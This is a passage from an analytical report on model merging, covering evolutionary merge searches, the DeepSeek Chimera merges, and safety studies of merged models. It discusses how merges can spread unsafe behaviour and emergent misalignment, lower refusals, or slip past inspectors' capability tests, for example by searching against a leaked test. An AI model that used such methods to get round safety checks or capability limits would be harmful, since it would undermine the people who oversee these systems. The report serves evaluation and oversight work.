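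A second set of scores in the same paper is stronger evidence against a new capability. The general Japanese tests also include MGSM, but with a different procedure, including different prompts and worked examples. WizardMath scored 38.8 percent, Shisa Gamma 29.6 percent, Abel 28.0 percent and the merge 50.0 percent. The merge led the best source model by about 11 points, compared with 22 under the first procedure. Fine-tuning WizardMath on 1,069 examples was enough to raise its score from 18.4 to 43.2 percent, which also weakens the case for a new capability.

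So the source models could do a good deal of Japanese mathematics under the right conditions. An inspector who ran the test once with the original prompts would have had little warning of the merge's score, but one who tried other prompts and a little fine-tuning would have found most of the skill in WizardMath alone. The merge's result is therefore much less surprising than it seems from the headline figures. The remaining gap of roughly 10 points is probably real, and it could matter if a rule set a limit at, say, 45 percent.

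Some cases are harder to explain by elicitation. One problem gave the dates of Risshun, the traditional first day of spring, in two successive years and asked for the sum of the months and days of Setsubun. A solver has to know that Setsubun falls the day before Risshun. The merged model answered correctly, and the source models shown beside it did not. WizardMath failed even with an English translation because it treated the two festivals as the same day, so translating the problem for an English mathematics model would not have been enough. In another case, about the inner volume of boxes with thick walls, WizardMath was right in English and the merged model was wrong in Japanese, so merging evidently lost some mathematical ability.

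The researchers' picture-reading model is a clearer example of combination. They merged Shisa Gamma, which can't process pictures, with the language part of LLaVA, a model that can process them but knows little about Japan. On 50 questions about pictures of Japanese life, the merged model scored 51.2 for overlap with reference answers, compared with LLaVA's 41.1. It recognised carp-shaped streamers as *koinobori*, which LLaVA had misnamed. No prompt could have made Shisa Gamma answer a question about a picture, so an inspector would have had to combine the models to see what they could do together.

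The merges recombined abilities that their source models already had, and sometimes this produced an ability that no source model showed on its own. The experiments give no evidence that merging can supply knowledge that every source model lacks. They also did not test prohibited skills, but if those behave like school mathematics, the models to worry about would be ones that each have part of a prohibited skill.

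### The search needs a test to aim at

An evolutionary search improves whatever its test measures, so a developer needs a test for the wanted skill. Scoring has to be automatic because the search involves so many answers, more than a million in the weight search. For school mathematics, a program can compare the last number in each answer with the correct one. Some prohibited skills, such as writing code that breaks into a test computer, would be just as easy to score. Others would be harder because only an expert or a laboratory experiment could show whether the model's instructions work.

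If inspectors published a test for a prohibited skill, along with its answer key, a developer could use it to search for a merged model that scores well. Keeping the questions secret would help, although the developer might write a rough substitute.

The substitute could be quite small. Mencattini and colleagues cut the number of problems used in the search from about a thousand to between 20 and 100. They estimated the rest of each merge's score with item response theory, a method for designing and scoring exams. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

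P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − α · γ))

where γ is a list of the model's abilities, α gives how much the question draws on each of them and β is the question's difficulty. The researchers measured the abilities of the source models on the full set of problems, and then assumed that a merge of two models has the abilities

γ(merge) = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂

The merge's answers to the small sample determine λ₁ and λ₂, and the formula then predicts its answers to the remaining questions. In the paper's tests, this gave better estimates than methods that ignored the source models. Inspectors could use this method to screen many more merges than they could test in full, but they would still have to build each merge and ask it some questions to find λ₁ and λ₂.

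### Cheaper searches

The smaller sample cut the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 50. Mencattini and colleagues tested 175 merges in 10 to 21 hours on one RTX 4090. *Model Merging* (2026), a longer treatment of the subject, still identifies repeatedly testing candidates as the main obstacle to evolutionary merging on home computers, and presents this method as a way around it.

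Merges made with less computation were less accurate. In Mencattini and colleagues' own test in the same Japanese mathematics setting, Akiba and colleagues' model scored 49 percent, while the merges made with less computation scored 34 percent with 20 problems, 38 percent with 30 or 50, and 42 percent with 100. They still clearly beat their source models, so someone with one gaming card can get much of the gain within a day.

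Evolutionary merging also worked in other languages. When the researchers merged mathematics models with models for individual European languages, the merged models beat both source models by 10 to 20 percent on translated GSM8K problems. A single merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models did better on school science questions in each language than the specialist model for that language. The largest gain was in Dutch, from 50 to 69 percent.

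Mencattini and colleagues tested whether the search had only adapted the models to the format of the prompts. They merged the Italian model with itself, and its score fell. They take this as strong evidence that mathematical skill passed between the models. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because merging a model with itself gives the search very little to vary. The test makes a pure formatting effect less likely, but it can't rule out that a different prompt would have brought out the skill in one of the source models.

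### Sakana AI's later method

In the original weight search, people had to decide which groups of weights would share a setting. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced a method, M2N2, that removes that choice. M2N2 keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. For each merge, it picks a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing proportion, then mixes the two models in that proportion before the point and in the reverse proportion after it. Repeated merges build up complicated mixing patterns. The method also favours pairs of models that succeed on different problems, and it rewards a model more for solving problems that few others in the archive can solve.

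The researchers merged a mathematics model with a model for shopping on a simulated website, both built on Llama 2. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics source | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping source | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merge by CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Merge by M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The M2N2 merge kept nearly all of the shopping skill but lost almost half of the mathematical skill. Each search took about 24 hours on four H100 data-centre chips. The merge has both skills in one file, but neither exceeds what a source model could do, and no task required both. An inspector who had tested the two source models would have overestimated the merge's mathematical ability.

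Abrantes and colleagues also merged image generators: one that handled Japanese prompts and three that worked mainly in English. They scored the candidates only on Japanese captions, but the merged model still understood English. It also produced more similar pictures for a Japanese prompt and its English translation than any source model did. A merge can therefore keep abilities that nobody selected for. A developer could unknowingly pass on a hazardous skill from a source model, although testing that source model should reveal it.

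### Larger models and the limits that remain

By 2026, developers were applying evolutionary merging to strong reasoning models. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes merged models with 4 to 35 billion weights that the Seoul company VIDRAFT made. Each merge took about one to five hours on one or two data-centre chips. The main model merges Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a version of it trained on reasoning traces written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

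On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the source models scored 85.5 and 86.2 percent and the merge scored 86.9 percent, a gain of one or two questions over the better source. A simple average of the source models scored 86.1 percent. When the researchers ran the evolutionary search without using their measurements of which parts of each model matter for reasoning, the merge scored 84.4 percent, lower than either source. Both source models were already good at this task, so there was little for a merge to combine. Kim and colleagues write that merging can't recover a skill that both source models lack.

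They also report a small merge across two different types of network, which would weaken the requirement for a shared base, but they say that doing this generally and at scale remains an open problem. Abrantes and colleagues warn that merging becomes impractical once models have diverged too far, and note that there is no standard measure of whether two models are compatible. Merging now costs less and involves larger models, but the source models still need to be closely related.

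Two other papers try to measure new capability directly, by taking the problems that every source model failed and counting how many the searched models solved. *Model Swarms* (2024), which moves a group of models through the space of possible weights, reports solving 36.0 to 53.5 percent of them. *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for a single merge of ten specialised versions of Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where a random guess among four answers would be right a quarter of the time, the merge solved 14.0 and 9.5 percent of such questions. On tests without answers to choose from, the figures were 6.3 percent for questions about a written passage and 2.3 percent for difficult mathematics.

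The papers' results may differ partly because a group of models gets several chances at each problem. Neither count can distinguish new skill from better elicitation or luck, because a source model that failed once might succeed with another prompt or on a second attempt. A fairer comparison would give the source models as many attempts and as much prompting as the search gave the merged model.

Wang and colleagues also extended merging beyond weighted combinations. They started with a weighted combination, added random noise to its weights, and moved towards the noisy versions that scored best. The resulting model scored 44.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 40.8 percent for the best source model and 38.3 percent for Akiba and colleagues' method. Abrantes and colleagues had left out random changes because such changes work poorly on large models, so the approach may not extend far beyond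 small ones. If it does, an inspector could test every weighted combination of the listed models and still not have tested the developer's final model.

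## The Chimera models and the merging of current large language models

The merges described so far involved models with at most 35 billion weights. In April 2025, the German firm TNG Technology Consulting released DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, a merge of two DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each. The source models were R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model from January 2025, and V3-0324, a March 2025 model that gives shorter answers without R1-style reasoning traces. Both are fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) describe how TNG made the merge, which they believe was the first to improve models of this size.

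### Swapping experts between two models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 37 billion, for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, a router selects 8 of 256 blocks of weights, called routed experts, to process the token. Other parts process every token, including the shared experts and the attention blocks, which relate a token to the text before it.

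The file of such a model consists of 91,991 tensors, or arrays of weights. For each tensor, the method either keeps V3-0324's version or takes a weighted average of the two models' versions, where α is R1's share. The developer chooses α and decides whether to merge all the tensors or only the routed experts. The developer also sets a threshold δ. If the typical difference between the two versions of a tensor is below δ, the method keeps V3-0324's.

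Klagges and colleagues first raised the threshold in half-and-half merges. The scores held up until the merge began to leave out many of R1's routed experts, while the answers got steadily shorter. This suggested that R1's reasoning ability depends mainly on its routed experts, and that the other parts of V3-0324 could work with them. In the released Chimera, all the routed experts come from R1 and everything else comes from V3-0324, so it contains no averaged weights.

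The figures for active weights show how uneven the split is. If the routed experts contain R billion weights, then

(671 − R) + (8/256) × R = 37

which gives R ≈ 654. R1 therefore supplied more than 97 percent of the Chimera's weights. Yet the few percent from V3-0324 were enough to change how the model reasons, since it writes about 40 percent fewer tokens than R1.

The construction took less than an hour of processor time, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025). Klagges and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP for each weight in a large model. Averaging two weights takes about three FLOP, and copying one takes none. Testing the results required much more equipment, because running a model of this size takes a server with eight data-centre chips.

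### Scores and answer lengths

The first tests put the Chimera at about R1's level. They averaged its results on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems, and MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Later tests were less flattering. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, a copy of TNG's own model card, acknowledges that the gap to R1 was larger than TNG had first published. The card also covers a second Chimera, R1T2, which TNG released in July 2025. R1T2 has a third source model, DeepSeek's updated R1-0528. These are the scores in percent:

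| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | First Chimera | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

TNG measured the Chimeras itself but took most of the DeepSeek scores from published results, so the test conditions may have differed.

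The first Chimera closed between two fifths and three quarters of the gap between V3-0324 and R1 on the two mathematics tests and the programming test. It beat R1 on GPQA Diamond by about one question. R1T2 did at least as well as R1 on all four tests but scored well below R1-0528. VentureBeat reported that R1T2's answers use less than 40 percent as many tokens as R1-0528's.

So the Chimeras are not examples of a new capability. An inspector who had tested R1-0528 would have known roughly the upper limit of R1T2's performance on these tests. The merges changed how much compute it takes to use the existing ability. If a model needs fewer tokens per answer, a user can make more attempts with the same chips, and the merge might even score higher than a stronger source model on a test that limits the length of answers.

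In October 2025 the Chimeras processed more than 10 billion tokens in a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *TNG Chimera model family* (2025). TNG made the Chimeras from public files, so an inspector who examined only the models that DeepSeek released would have missed two widely used models.

### An abrupt change halfway

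Klagges and colleagues also made merges with a range of α values. General ability rose smoothly as R1's share increased, and none of the merges was broken, which makes it easy to search for a good one. But use of the marker with which R1 ends its reasoning trace, and which V3-0324 doesn't use, changed abruptly. The researchers started every answer with the marker that opens a trace and counted how often the closing one followed. Merges usually produced the closing marker only when R1's share was at least 0.504. Answer length also rose steeply around the halfway point.

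A tester who examined only V3-0324 and R1 would learn that one model shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. A merge with equal shares rarely shows it, though one might expect it to do so about half the time or in a weaker form. A merge with a share of 0.51 usually does, even though moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes each weight by only a hundredth of the difference between the source models. So an inspector can't assume that a model with nearly the same weights as a tested one will behave nearly the same way.

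The change inside the model may be more gradual than it looks. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a small lead in the scores can make one token far more likely than its rivals. Suppose the closing marker's score is 20 below its main rival's in V3-0324 and 20 above it in R1, and the gap g changes steadily with R1's share:

g = 40α − 20, P(marker) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

With these invented numbers, the probability is 2 percent at α = 0.4 and 98 percent at α = 0.6, so a steady change in the scores would look like a sudden switch in the output. If this is what happened, an inspector with access to the weights could measure the marker's probability and see it rise before the marker appeared in any answers. Klagges and colleagues don't report these probabilities, so this is only a plausible explanation.

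The marker was also already present in R1's output. A behaviour that appeared only in the middle of the range would be a more serious problem for someone testing the source models. No such behaviour appeared in the Chimera experiments, but they covered only a few behaviours, none of which an agreement would be likely to prohibit.

### Most merges of public models gain little

TNG chose source models that complemented each other. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged models without selecting them this way. They downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. These included models for Italian, finance and theorem proving, and one for evaluating offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. They used six methods to merge random groups of 2 to 10 versions,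 and then all twelve, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense.

Only plain task arithmetic reliably gave a worthwhile gain. These are its average scores when it merged all twelve versions:

| Base model | Base score (%) | Best source model (%) | Merge against base (points) | Merge against best source (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
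| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 59.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | 54.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 58.1 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The merge beat its best source model in three of four cases, each time by less than two points. For the two Qwen models, about half of that lead exists because the version listed as the best source model scored below the base model. This conflicts with the study's other figures, which show a quarter to a third of the Qwen versions beating the base, so the Qwen leads may be overstated. On average, TIES stayed within a fraction of a point of the base. Two newer methods, which reshape the main directions of the weight changes, lowered scores by an average of 2.4 and 5.4 points with twelve source models.

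Hitit and colleagues explain the small gains by cancellation. The task vectors of the twelve versions were nearly at right angles, and the researchers averaged them rather than adding them in full. If n task vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, then

length of the average = (length of one vector) / √n

For twelve models, the averaged vector is 29 percent of the original length, and the merge keeps only a twelfth of each model's own change. The merged model therefore stays close to the base model, which makes it safe but unremarkable. When the researchers added the vectors without averaging, accuracy dropped quickly as they increased the scaling factor.

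Another, more orderly experiment used three mathematics models and three medical models. A merge of all six did almost as well on each subject as a merge of the three models for that subject. So distinct specialist models can be combined into one set of weights with little loss, at least in this case. But the experiment compared merges with other merges, so it doesn't show that the combined model could do anything its source models could not.

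### Scores and what a model encodes

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, studied the same question by examining the models' internals. They merged the 7-billion-weight chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with its mathematics version, and separately with its programming version, using five methods. On standard tests, most merged models scored between their two source models. The simple methods did best, while models merged with TIES, with or without DARE, often scored below both source models.

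The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic properties, such as a word's grammatical form, from the numbers in each model's last layer. Some merged models encoded more information about word forms and sentence structure than either source model, most clearly the merges with the mathematics version. How much a model encoded was only weakly related to its test scores, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.33 even for the most closely related properties.

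Sigrist and Waldis warn that a merged model's better scores may be superficial, but they didn't show that any particular gain was. In their merges, the encoded information improved while the scores mostly didn't. This gives inspectors a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a full account of what merging has changed. But a model can't necessarily use the information a classifier can read from it, and encoding more information about grammar is very different from having a dangerous skill.

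### Why both kinds of result can be true

These modest results are compatible with the success of Akiba and colleagues' Japanese mathematics model, which beat its best source model by 22 points. That merge used three carefully chosen source models, and a search through 1,000 candidates tuned it for one task that needed two separate skills. The best settings also amplified the changes from fine-tuning, whereas Hitit and colleagues' averaging shrank them. Few of Hitit and colleagues' 16 tests needed skills from two different specialists, so there was less to gain from merging.

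Averages over many tests can also hide a large change in one of them. The biggest gain on a single test in the study was 13 percent, on questions about how physical objects behave. It came from merging all twelve versions of the smallest Llama using the method with the worst average results. With so many combinations of model, method and test, the largest gain is probably partly due to luck. Still, a rule prohibiting one skill would depend on that skill's score, so a merged model could violate it even if it were worse at nearly everything else.

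The systematic study is therefore a good guide to what a casual merge of public models will do, which is usually very little. It is a weaker guide to what a developer could achieve by choosing source models for a particular skill and keeping the best of a thousand attempts. If prohibited skills behave like the harmless ones in these studies, inspectors could worry less about random combinations of models.

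### Merging in developers' own training

By 2026, merging had become an ordinary step in making some large models. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), training on many subjects at once can cause them to interfere with each other, so leading developers often train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine the specialists.

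The largest example with a detailed public account comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained five specialists from one 375-billion-weight model, for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included recognizing when not to answer. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days. Merging the five took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The team then tested the merged model for remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, and spent another 8.6 days fine-tuning it.

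Companies also merge models for internal use. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes one such model, built for general corporate use. Long training on a single subject had made each specialist model worse at general tasks, so the developers merged three of them and tried many mixing proportions to find the best. Further fine-tuning after the merge made the model slightly worse at following instructions and calling software functions.

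Some developers merge models even earlier, during pre-training. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes splitting a small model's training into four branches with different data for a few hundred steps and then averaging them. On four of five tests of common sense and general knowledge, the averaged model beat the best branch by at most about half a point. On the fifth, it lost by 1.7 points.

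It's less clear whether merging specialists works as well as the alternatives. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a merge of two specialists with one model trained on both sets of tasks, which involved operating simulated apps. It found no significant difference, but the test was too coarse to rule out a small one. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), combining the mathematics and programming changes to a 7-billion-weight model produced a model that was worse at competition mathematics than the mathematics specialist. *Replay, Don't Resample* also describes merging as often second-best, and some developers combine specialists by distillation instead.

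Attempts to shorten reasoning by merging models have also had mixed results. The Chimeras reasoned more briefly with a modest loss of accuracy. Klagges and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, tried merging a model that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly. A model trained with a penalty for long answers used tokens more efficiently than the merged one. Other researchers found it hard to shorten the answers of merged models with 14 and 32 billion weights without harming their reasoning.

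When a developer cooperates, these practices mainly affect when an inspector should test. Testing the five K2-Horizon specialists would not have covered the released model, so the inspector has to test after the last merge and the last round of fine-tuning. Open releases are harder to deal with. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. These are valuable for research, but they also give anyone who wants to merge models a large supply of closely related files.

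### Moving reasoning between models

A developer may not need to merge two complete models. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) isolates the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model after ordinary fine-tuning, and expresses it as a task vector. Adding this vector to another compatible model improved its reasoning. A vector from mathematics training also improved coding. The transfer takes two operations on the weights and finishes in seconds, so the recipient's developer can skip the reinforcement learning.

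Subtracting the vector lowered the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 11.8 percent. The paper treats this as strong evidence that reasoning is a separate component that developers can move between models. The drop is weaker evidence than the improvements, because subtracting a large change from a model's weights could damage its mathematics for other reasons. The improvements may also be partly elicitation, since a model can have the knowledge to solve a problem without habitually working through it step by step.

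Even so, elicitation this easy would matter to an inspector. If someone publishes a reasoning vector for a popular base model, anyone can apply it to the many models made from that base, including ones that have already passed a test. An inspector could prepare by adding known vectors to a model before testing it. This would take little extra work for each vector, but it wouldn't cover vectors that someone publishes later or keeps private.

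## Safety tests before and after merging

Safety tests can measure refusal, knowledge or skill. A refusal test counts how often a model declines harmful requests. A knowledge test checks which facts a model can recall or recognise, usually with multiple-choice questions. A skill test checks whether it can do a task, such as writing a working program. One model can get very different results on these tests, because a model that declines to explain something may still answer multiple-choice questions about it correctly. A limit on what AI systems can do would mainly concern knowledge and skill, but most experiments on merging and safety measure refusal.

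### Merging can spread unsafe behaviour

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies of how merging affects refusals. The researchers used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They merged general chat models, which refused most harmful requests, with specialist models that refused fewer. They gave each model 1,733 harmful requests, and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

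For each set of source models, they first tried a fixed grid of merge settings and kept the merge that was most accurate in the specialist's subject. They then ran an evolutionary search like Akiba and colleagues', scoring the candidates only on subject questions. Finally, they repeated the search with safety examples added. These are the percentages of safe answers when they merged with TIES:

| Source models | Least safe source | Safest source | Grid | Search on subject questions | Search with safety examples |
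|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM (biology) | 48.3 | 97.9 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (science) | 64.8 | 91.5 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | 65.0 | 91.6 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

All three merges of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM were also more accurate in biology than either source model. But the subject-only search scored merges on subject knowledge and gave no weight to refusals, and two of its merges gave fewer safe answers than their least safe source. An inspector who had treated the worst source score as a lower limit would have overestimated the safety score of one merge by 3 points and the other by 16.

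The researchers found the same problem in a merge published on Hugging Face and downloaded more than 3,000 times. Its seven source models answered between 61.8 and 93.0 percent of the requests safely, while the merge answered 53.0 percent safely. But the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for the Llama merges, which all stayed closer to the safer source.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat refusal as one more skill for the search to preserve. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, and collected the source models' refusals as the correct answers. The search then minimised

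total loss = safety loss + α × subject loss

with α set to 0.3. Each search took about 45 minutes on four data-centre chips. The Llama merge recovered nearly all of its refusals with no loss of accuracy in biology. This works only if at least one source model refuses reliably and the developer wants a safe model. It also leaves the merged model's knowledge where it was, so it would do little to enforce a limit on capabilities.

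### Experiments that disagree

The merging method can matter more for safety than the source models. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged a chat version of Mistral 7B with a mathematics version. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the source models gave harmful answers 54.75 and 46 percent of the time. The merges ranged from 16 to 63.75 percent, depending on the method. The lowest figure came from the researchers' own method, which is designed to protect the weights that matter most for safety. But that merge was safer partly because it gave up the mathematics skill that was the reason for merging. It scored 50.3 percent on the school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 50.2 for the chat model and 75.4 for the mathematics model.

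Ma and colleagues' results for Llama 3 were more predictable. The chat version gave harmful answers 21.5 percent of the time and the mathematics version 42 percent, and the rates for models merged by the established methods fell between the two.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, also found that merged models fell between their source models on safety. They fine-tuned one copy of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, on general data and another on safety data. The first copy gave 41.4 percent fewer harmful answers than the original, and the second gave 64.4 percent fewer. Four merges of the two gave between 45.2 and 58.2 percent fewer. A second round with a different training method showed the same pattern. General quality was harder to predict, since five of the eight merges beat both their source models.

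One developer trained all of these source models in the same way from the same starting point, while Hammoud and colleagues used models from several developers. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Ma and colleagues' Llama models also came from different developers.

Merging can restore refusals. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as medical conversations, often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged such fine-tuned models with the chat models they came from. This often reduced harmful answers to near the original level while keeping the new skill.

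*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) offers an explanation for much of this. Zhou and Rodolà used models that had been fine-tuned to give bad advice in one field and had then begun to behave badly on unrelated questions too. When they merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, the merge kept 83 to 96 percent of this general misbehaviour, but at most about 1 percent remained when they merged one of these models with a harmless model in equal parts. They conclude that test results for one source model apply to the merge only if the other source models share the behaviour.

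Their results for merges with a smaller share of the harmless model are more worrying for an inspector. When the harmless model made up 40 percent of the merge, one medical model kept 10 percent of its general misbehaviour but 37 percent of its bad medical advice. An inspector who tested this merge only with general questions might think that merging had fixed the problem.

The explanation is incomplete, because Ma and colleagues' two Mistral models had similar rates of harmful answers, yet their merges varied widely. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to an unchanged base model, so their results may not hold for merges of all the weights.

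### Refusal without recognition

Merging can preserve one safety behaviour and destroy another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model. One copy learned to sort medical requests into four levels of harm. The other learned to refuse harmful requests even when the wording disguised them. The researchers then merged the copies in equal parts by four methods, including SLERP, which averages two models along a curve rather than a straight line. The table gives percentages:

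| Model | Harm levels correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models refused nearly as often as before but lost most or all of their classification ability. An inspector who ran only the refusal test would have seen a drop of 3 to 7 points and might have concluded that merging had changed little.

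The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so one model's training did not directly oppose the other's. Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in the vectors' size. In every layer, the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large as the classifier's, and they prevailed in 73.5 percent of the cases where the two models' changes had opposite signs. The refusal model had also trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000.

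To check whether the amount of data was responsible, the researchers made the datasets closer in size by training a new refusal model on 9,000 examples, then repeated the merges. Models merged with three of the four methods still classified at most 10.5 percent of harm levels correctly. TIES with DARE improved, but only to 20.0 percent, and the resulting model refused just 29.2 percent of attacks. The rerun doesn't fully isolate the effect of dataset size, because the new refusal model was also weaker before merging, refusing 77.0 percent of attacks. Scaling the two original task vectors to the same length before merging would be a cleaner test.

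Guessing among the four levels would give a classification score of about 25 percent. The merged model scored 0.6 percent, so it probably did not name a level in most of its answers. It may have refused or answered in another format, in which case it could still have some ability to recognise harm that better elicitation might recover. The study covers only one small model, one pair of behaviours and equal mixing proportions.

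### A broken model can look safe

A low rate of harmful answers may mean only that the merge no longer produces sensible text. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, tested refusal, knowledge and skill together. They merged a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned for safety with a reasoning model from the same family. These are some of the results in percent:

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful answers (HarmBench) |
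|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned source | 69.4 | 71.7 | 8 |
| Reasoning source | 87.2 | 52.5 | 46 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 62.1 | 40 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 23.1 | 2 |
| DARE | 0.5 | 26.0 | 0 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 72.7 | 8 |

The TIES and DARE merges had the safest scores on HarmBench, but their output had collapsed. They could solve almost no mathematics problems, and their knowledge scores were about what random guessing among four answers would give.

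ReasonAny, the researchers' own method, takes different weights from each source model and leaves out any that seem important to both. The merged model kept the refusals and knowledge of one source and nearly all of the other's ability in school mathematics. On a set of harder competition problems, it solved 33.3 percent, while the reasoning model solved 60.0 percent. Even so, this merge is more relevant to a limit on capabilities than the refusal experiments. If hazardous knowledge and general reasoning can be combined in this way, a merged model could be more useful for a prohibited task than either source model. This is still a guess, because the experiment tested only ordinary knowledge and reasoning.

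### Hazardous knowledge and the "safety floor"

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured hazardous knowledge directly. They merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests and behave safely. The instruction-tuned model's share ranged from 10 to 90 percent in 10-point steps.

Their knowledge test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), which uses the same test. The test's creators held back the most sensitive material, including 122 biology questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models scored about the same on these as on the published ones, which makes WMDP a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. But choosing the right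 answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, so a high score doesn't demonstrate practical skill.

Hu and colleagues also used ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which a higher score is safer. The results in percent were:

| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Toxicity safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, nine merges | 60.7–62.5 | 57.8–59.3 |
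| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 58.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, nine merges | 57.2–58.8 | 43.2–58.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 56.4 | 86.4 |

In the merged models, hazardous knowledge barely changed, but toxicity safety fell sharply. For Qwen, mixing in 10 percent of the base model lowered the safety score from 82.8 to 58.1. A change proportional to the mix would have lowered it only to about 80.6. The source models' scores therefore predicted the merged models' hazardous knowledge well but their toxicity safety poorly.

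Hu and colleagues argue that this creates no new risk. Because the public can already download the base model, they call it the "safety floor" and say that any merge with it must be at least as safe. Anyone who has both files can make these merges, but that doesn't mean each merge is as safe as the base, and the paper's own figures fit the claim poorly. Every Qwen merge scored below the base on toxicity safety. All nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both of their source models.

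The differences are small. No merge beat its better source by more than 2.4 points on WMDP, and the standard error of a score is about 0.8 points if the researchers used all 3,668 questions. Neighbouring merges are also nearly the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. These results do not show that merging created hazardous knowledge.

A bigger problem with the argument is that a merge can be much more useful than the base model. The Gemma merge with 90 percent of the instruction-tuned model followed 76.2 percent of a set of precise instructions, compared with 77.1 percent for the instruction-tuned model and 19.4 percent for the base. Yet the merge's toxicity safety score was 58.2, compared with 86.4 for the instruction-tuned model. Someone with harmful aims might well prefer the merge to either of the models it was made from.

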